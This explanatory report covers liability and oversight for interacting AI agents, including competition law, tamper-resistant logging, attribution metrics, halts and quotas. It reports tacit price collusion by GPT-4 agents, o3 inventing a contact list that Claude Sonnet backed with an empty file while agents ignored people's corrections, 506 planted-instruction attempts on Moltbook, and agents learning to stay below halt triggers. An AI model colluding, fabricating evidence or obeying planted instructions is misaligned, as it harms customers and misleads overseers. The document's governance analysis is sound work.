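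Liability is harder to assign in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, where two GPT-4 agents reached high prices without any agreement or message between their owners. German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software may also have raised prices without an agreement. Regulators could look for an agreement with a shared supplier, but a station owner who bought the software independently has probably not broken Article 101, so drivers who pay more may have no one to sue.

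A legal claim is easier to make when a shared supplier pools its customers' private data. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data when its software calculates rents, and to train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate case brought by tenants, more than two dozen property companies had agreed by October 2025 to pay over $141 million, including $50 million from the landlord Greystar.

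Competitors can sometimes share an algorithm legally. In August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The court held that the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels. The plaintiffs had already dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another.

Two states have since changed their laws. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business to adopt the price it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case to trial, because claimants no longer have to allege at the outset facts that tend to rule out independent action. But two shopkeepers who each choose the same AI model, without contact or coercion, would probably not break this law. New York has gone further for housing. Since December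 2025, landlords there may not knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that combines several landlords' data.

Regulators can also change the market without accusing anyone. Since 2023, Germany's competition authority has been able to order remedies when an inquiry into an industry finds that competition is seriously and persistently disrupted, even if no firm has broken the law. This suits harm that nobody agreed to cause, although it does not compensate customers who have already paid too much.

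### Does the law assume a single system?

Srinivasan argues that current liability rules assume that a person authorised a particular AI system to act and that its developer can be identified. Both assumptions can fail when agents recruit one another. For example, an employer is liable for what its employees do at work, but Srinivasan doubts that a court could apply this rule to a chain of agents that no one person authorised. She also argues that courts cannot apportion fault among the developers without a record of what passed between their agents.

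The last point has a good reply, because courts have long held several people liable for one loss without measuring each contribution exactly. Under joint and several liability, the gallery has to prove that X was at fault and helped cause a loss that nobody can sensibly divide, but it does not have to prove X's share of the damage. X can then argue with Y and Z about their shares, and it is better placed than the gallery to know what their agents did.

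Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also thinks the problem is familiar, comparing it to assigning responsibility within a company or an aircraft's flight system. He holds that whoever is free to accept or reject a service is responsible for accepting it, and that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. X would therefore be responsible for accepting what Y's agent offered. But Burgess applies the same reasoning to the end user, who chose to use the whole chain. That would make the gallery partly responsible for a combination it never saw, which is hard to reconcile with the EU's rule that manufacturers cannot use contracts to shift liability onto the people they injure.

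The older cases help less with finding the defendants. The injured hunter knew which two men had fired, and Sindell knew which drug her mother had taken, but the gallery may not know that Z exists. For ordinary goods, the Product Liability Directive makes a distributor liable if the injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. There is no equivalent rule for an agent that cannot identify the agents it used.

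Srinivasan proposes compulsory records of each handover, a standard way of identifying agents, and a clear rule for dividing liability. One option she gives is to presume that the orchestrating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. X would then have to pay the gallery first and recover what it could from Y and Z, so it would have a strong reason to keep records and avoid partners that could not pay. The presumption would not help with peer agents with no orchestrator, like those in the late delivery. Anyone harmed by such a group would still need to find a company to sue and prove a case against it.

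## What makes outcomes traceable and someone answerable?

The gallery can sue only companies it knows about, and X, Y and Z can settle their shares only if somebody recorded what their agents did. Whether anyone could have required those records in advance depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels, defined by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

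| Level | Example | Who can impose measures |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | An insurer's claims system | The insurer |
| Several organisations share rules | Sales agents in an online marketplace | Each seller for its own agents, and the marketplace for what passes between them |
| No common authority | Agents that meet on public websites | Each organisation for its own agents only |

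An organisation can change levels without noticing. An insurer may design its claims system for human customers, but once a customer uses an AI agent to file a claim, the insurer no longer runs every agent involved.

### Records and identities inside one organisation

An organisation that runs every agent can impose any measure it likes. The most basic is to record every action and handoff, which the AI agent standard AIUC-1 already requires.

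Reid and colleagues also recommend that agents hand over work on a fixed form instead of in free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company's chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request that omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would have found the airport field empty and asked for the missing information.

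A form also makes errors easier to trace, because an investigator can see which field was left empty and which agent filled in the form. But it works only if both agents read the fields the same way, and the late delivery began with a "deadline" field that they read differently. It therefore helps to log both each message and how the receiving agent interpreted it.

A record of an action is little use if nobody can tell who acted. If 100 copies of an agent share one account, the log shows only that the account placed an order. Each running copy needs its own identity, linked to a named person who oversees its behaviour. Companies can usually arrange this with the systems that control their employees' access. Identities also help when someone needs to shut agents down. If an orchestrator stops, its subagents may keep running with nobody in charge, so stopping it should also stop every agent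 it started.

The organisation that keeps a log may have a reason to alter it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, grade logs by how well they resist this:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- Level 1: the system accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones.
- Level 2: each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so changing an entry breaks the chain.
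- Level 3: a digital signature also allows an outsider to check the log without trusting the organisation.

Signing a log after an incident does not prove that nobody altered it earlier.

Delay is a weak reason for not keeping signed records of AI agents' actions. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that checks each action before it happens and writes a signed record. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless actions. It was more reliable at recording which agent carried out an action than at recording who had originally asked for it. Members of the same team built Aegis, so an independent test would be useful.

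### How far back a log reaches

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log connects actions to the people behind them. Every action has a responsibility chain, which runs from the component that carried it out back to the person or organisation that started the work. The recovered part of a chain is the longest unbroken stretch that the log supports, beginning with the component that acted. The measures cover only actions to which some policy could apply, such as payments and messages:

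Attribution Completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions

Attribution Chain Depth = total length of the recovered chains / all relevant actions

In an invented example, a hotel's agents take ten relevant actions in one afternoon.

| Actions | True chain | Components in the log | Recovered length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (bookings) | Booking agent, manager | Both | 2 of 2 |
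| 5–7 (payments) | Payment agent, planner, manager | All three | 3 of 3 |
| 8–9 (refunds) | Refund tool, payment agent, planner, manager | Refund tool | 1 of 4 |
| 10 (refund) | Refund tool, payment agent, planner, manager | Refund tool, manager | 1 of 4 |

Seven of the ten chains are complete, so Attribution Completeness is 70%. Attribution Chain Depth is (4 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 1)/10 = 2.0, compared with 2.9 if every chain were complete. The manager's name does not raise the score for action 10, because the log has no record of how the request got from the manager to the refund tool.

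One measure can change without the other. If the log had also included the payment agent and the planner for actions 8 and 9, depth would have risen to 2.4, but completeness would have stayed at 70% because nobody could still show that the manager had started those refunds. Both measures count every action equally, although the three incomplete chains here are the refunds, which may be the only actions anyone disputes.

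Calculating either measure requires knowing the true chains. A company can calculate them in a trial where it knows who asked for what, but an investigator with a damaged log cannot tell how much is missing.

Even a log with thousands of entries can lack the field needed to check a rule. If the hotel requires approval for large refunds but does not record approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the refunds broke the rule. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a separate result, so that a company cannot present a missing record as compliance.

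The main objection to relying on logs is that even a complete log does not establish how much of a joint effect to attribute to each sender. A complete log of the five equal senders would show who sent each request, but each sender's share of the effect would still depend on the method chosen to calculate it.

For joint outcomes, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with an interaction graph, where an arrow from one component to another means that the first one's output influenced the second one's action. For the five senders, all the arrows would lead to one service, which is a reason to ask why its operator had set no limit. But agents can affect each other through a shared medium without exchanging messages, so the log must also include what each agent read, as De Marzo and colleagues' record of the wiki did.

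Sometimes only the agents' final text survives. Members of Nian's team developed a method that hides a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, which someone with the right key can detect later. In tests with all names removed, it identified the right agent between 21% and 25% of the time, while other methods did so at most about 4% of the time. It could help an investigator with no other evidence, but it is far too unreliable to support an accusation.

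### Testing and halting the whole system

Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, so Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, beginning with a few agents in a sandbox. Testers should also introduce faults, such as a delayed reply, a corrupted message or a missing subagent, and measure whether the system contains them or makes them worse. A test that delayed one of Amazon's Enactors while another was cleaning up might have exposed their defect before October 2025.

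Such tests require many runs because the same starting point can lead to different results. The number of possible interactions also grows very quickly with the number of agents, and agents may adapt to one another after release. Most existing tests therefore use simplified simulations, and there is no agreed way to tell how well their results apply to real use.

An organisation can also test its human reviewers by putting known errors into their queue and counting how many they catch, or by asking them to reconstruct a finished run and explain where someone could have intervened. Reviewers who cannot reconstruct and explain a run with plenty of time are unlikely to manage it during an incident.

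A common recommendation is to use different models for different agents, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that this reduced the overlap between two agents' failures. The failures are still not independent, however. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

One example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to find it. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Having different models in the group did not prevent the mistake. A label on the file showing who had created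 it, and from what source, would have made the mistake easier to spot.

Unlike most of these measures, limits and halts can work before anyone knows which agent is at fault. In Anthropic's flooded queue, agents asked for a place up to 30 times a second, so a limit of one request a second per agent could have cut the traffic by up to 97%. The best evidence for halts from a real incident is the five-second pause in the Flash Crash. The market recovered, but one case is not enough to tell how often a pause would help.

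### Automatic correction in simulations

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) combines several of these measures. A shared record tracks what agents do, a detector looks for harmful patterns, and a formula estimates which agents contributed most. The method then corrects those agents while the system keeps running.

The detector adds up small signs of trouble, so it can react to a persistent rise even if no single reading is extreme. Suppose a queue normally holds ten jobs and the operator tolerates two more. Every minute, the detector adds the current number of jobs minus 12 to a running total, which never goes below zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 15. Readings of 11, 18, 19 and 20 produce totals of 0, 6, 13 and 21, so the alarm sounds on the fourth reading.

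The method divides responsibility in proportion to each agent's weight, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.8 for every link between the agent's action and the harm. If A's action led directly to the harm and B's led to it through one other action, their weights are 0.8 and 0.64, so A's share is 56% and B's is 44%. If the chosen number were 0.5 instead of 0.8, A's share would be 67%. The method finds the links with a statistical test of whether one event helps to predict another. This test can wrongly indicate influence between two agents that were only responding to the same news.

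Alqithami tested the method in simulations of two games. In one, agents shared a limited resource, and in the other they contributed to a common fund. Taking too much or contributing too little counted as a violation. The same agents committed fewer violations with the method than without it in 96% of 324 combinations of settings, and the median reduction was 11.9%. The table shows violation rates for one version of the resource game.

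| Agents | No added measures | Full method | Fixed limit on requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0% | 41.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 75.4% | 62.6% | 0% |
| 100 | 70.6% | 63.4% | 0% |

The fixed limit, which prevented agents from taking too much, did better than the adaptive method in every case, with higher total rewards and less inequality. To set a fixed limit, someone must know in advance which act to prevent, which is easy for an excessive request but hard for tacit collusion. Where a limit is possible, these results are a good reason to try it first.

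In the same experiments, penalties alone had almost no effect, while a patch that blocked the forbidden action did about as well as the full adaptive method. Without the step that attributes responsibility, the improvement disappeared, presumably because the method could no longer identify which agents to patch. Attribution was therefore useful for directing repairs, even though the exact shares of responsibility are partly arbitrary.

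These results are weaker evidence about emergent harm than the title suggests. Each violation was one agent's own act, so the simulations did not test harms like the German petrol prices, where every act could look acceptable. The method ranked the right agent as most responsible 97% of the time in runs where 10% of the agents were hostile, but those runs had culprits to find. The agents were also small programs that learned from rewards, not language models, and the simulations did not include the signed record.

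Alqithami also proves an upper limit on the long-run violation rate:

limit = (false-alarm rate × length of penalty) / (total penalty − attacker's greatest expected gain)

With a false-alarm rate of 5% and penalties that last 25 steps, the numerator is 1.25. If the total penalty exceeds the attacker's gain by 1, the limit on violations is 125%, which guarantees nothing. Lowering the limit below 10% would require a penalty that exceeds the gain by more than 12.5.

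The method's settings can greatly affect its results. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) describes an earlier version with an option to redistribute resources between agents. Redistribution raised the average reward from 4 to 240 in one case with 50 agents, but in another with ten agents it lowered the average from 274 to 81 and increased inequality.

A central controller can also become a single point of failure. If all messages go through one server, a crash can stop the whole system, and an attacker who takes over the server controls everything. Alqithami spreads the records over several servers, requires a majority of them to agree to each change, and claims that the system needs only one more server than the number of crashes it must survive. This is wrong, because two crashes among three servers leave only one, which is not a majority. Surviving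 two crashes would take five servers. Extra copies also do not protect against a defect they share, as Amazon's three Enactors showed.

### An owner for the joint outcome

Because some harms have no decisive step, Reid and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand who will answer for the system's results. Responsibility can belong to a role, such as the owner of the whole claims process, so that it doesn't depend on whether an investigator later identifies the agent at fault. This would prevent cases where every component has an owner but nobody has the job of checking what the components do together. They base the recommendation on how organisations already manage people, and cite no experiment that tests it on groups of agents.

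A named owner with no real control can become a scapegoat, or what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The owner therefore needs the authority to stop agents, withdraw their permissions and reverse their actions, and enough time to do so. Reid and colleagues suggest capping reviewers' workload and slowing the agents down whenever it exceeds the cap.

In the hospital example, one employee had to approve 400 orders in an eight-hour day. If a proper check takes six minutes, one person can do 80 a day, so the hospital needs either to have five reviewers or to send fewer orders for review. If it keeps one reviewer and the same number of orders, it has chosen not to check most of them properly, and whoever made that choice should answer for it.

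### Several organisations under shared rules

When agents from different organisations interact in a marketplace or under a standing contract, each organisation controls only its own agents. The contract can define terms, require joint tests, and specify who settles disputes and what evidence counts. Whoever runs the shared system can enforce message formats, check identities, set quotas and halt activity.

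Voluntary restraint is unlikely to be enough, because an organisation whose agents take less of a shared resource may lose out to others. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models managed a common resource, such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. The 100 hospitals were in a similar position. Their supplier could have ended the panic buying by limiting each hospital to 120 boxes, to keep total orders within its stock of 12,000.

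A quota works best when everyone knows it, but Reid and colleagues advise keeping the trigger for an automatic halt secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below it. Secrecy makes it harder for participants to check whether the operator treated them fairly. An outside auditor who knows the trigger could reduce that problem.

Sellers have little reason to look for collusion between their pricing agents, because it raises their profits. The marketplace would have to make them share monitoring data and then check it for prices that move together, although matching prices alone would not prove collusion. A marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may not want to look closely either, which is an argument for giving a regulator access to the data.

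Records are harder to combine across companies than inside one. Each company's log usually ends at its own boundary, and Nian and colleagues regard reaching a joint verdict from several companies' partial logs as an open problem. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* compares how well different systems can supply six kinds of evidence about a decision. Systems with fixed rules can supply five of the six almost automatically, while systems of AI agents cannot fully supply any. The comparison is theoretical and did not measure working systems, but it fits the gallery's difficulty in finding out about Z.

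Labelling each instruction or piece of data with its origin, and keeping the label through every handoff, could make outcomes easier to trace. If X, Y and Z had done this, an investigator could have followed the request to cut the electricity bill from one company to the next. All three would have had to agree on the labels beforehand, which is difficult when X's agent finds its partners while running.

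Privacy is another obstacle, because a full log may contain customers' personal details and business secrets. Companies can keep the contents private and share only a code calculated from each message. In a dispute, Y produces the message and the others check that it matches the code. This would stop Y from altering the record of its dehumidifier settings, but not from deleting it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with laws on limiting personal data, and that they have not established which privacy methods would preserve enough evidence.

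### Agents with no common authority

On the open internet, an agent may deal with others whose owners are unknown and have agreed to nothing. Over 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers found 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents to follow. An organisation can protect itself by using one agent, with no power to act, to read public pages and pass rewritten versions to its other agents. It can also restrict what its agents may do outside the organisation, though this makes them less useful.

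These precautions protect the organisation that takes them but do little for anyone its agents harm. Injured parties would benefit more if each agent had a reliable identity that could be traced to a person or company. A reputation system needs this too, since otherwise an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. No one can force every agent on the internet to carry an identity, but organisations can refuse to deal with agents that lack one. If enough did so, the agents' owners would be under pressure to provide one.

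Standards could help organisations agree on such a rule, but official guidance still offers little technical detail about groups of agents. According to Alqithami, the EU's AI Act and the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recognise collective risks without explaining how to trace them. Methods for managing a single agent, such as limiting its permissions, are much better established.

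Progress is also slow because companies rarely publish their failures. Public databases mostly contain incidents that have already become news, but Reid and colleagues consider the failures that companies catch internally the most useful for governance. For example, a near miss that a halt contained would be evidence that the halt worked, but other organisations seldom hear about it.
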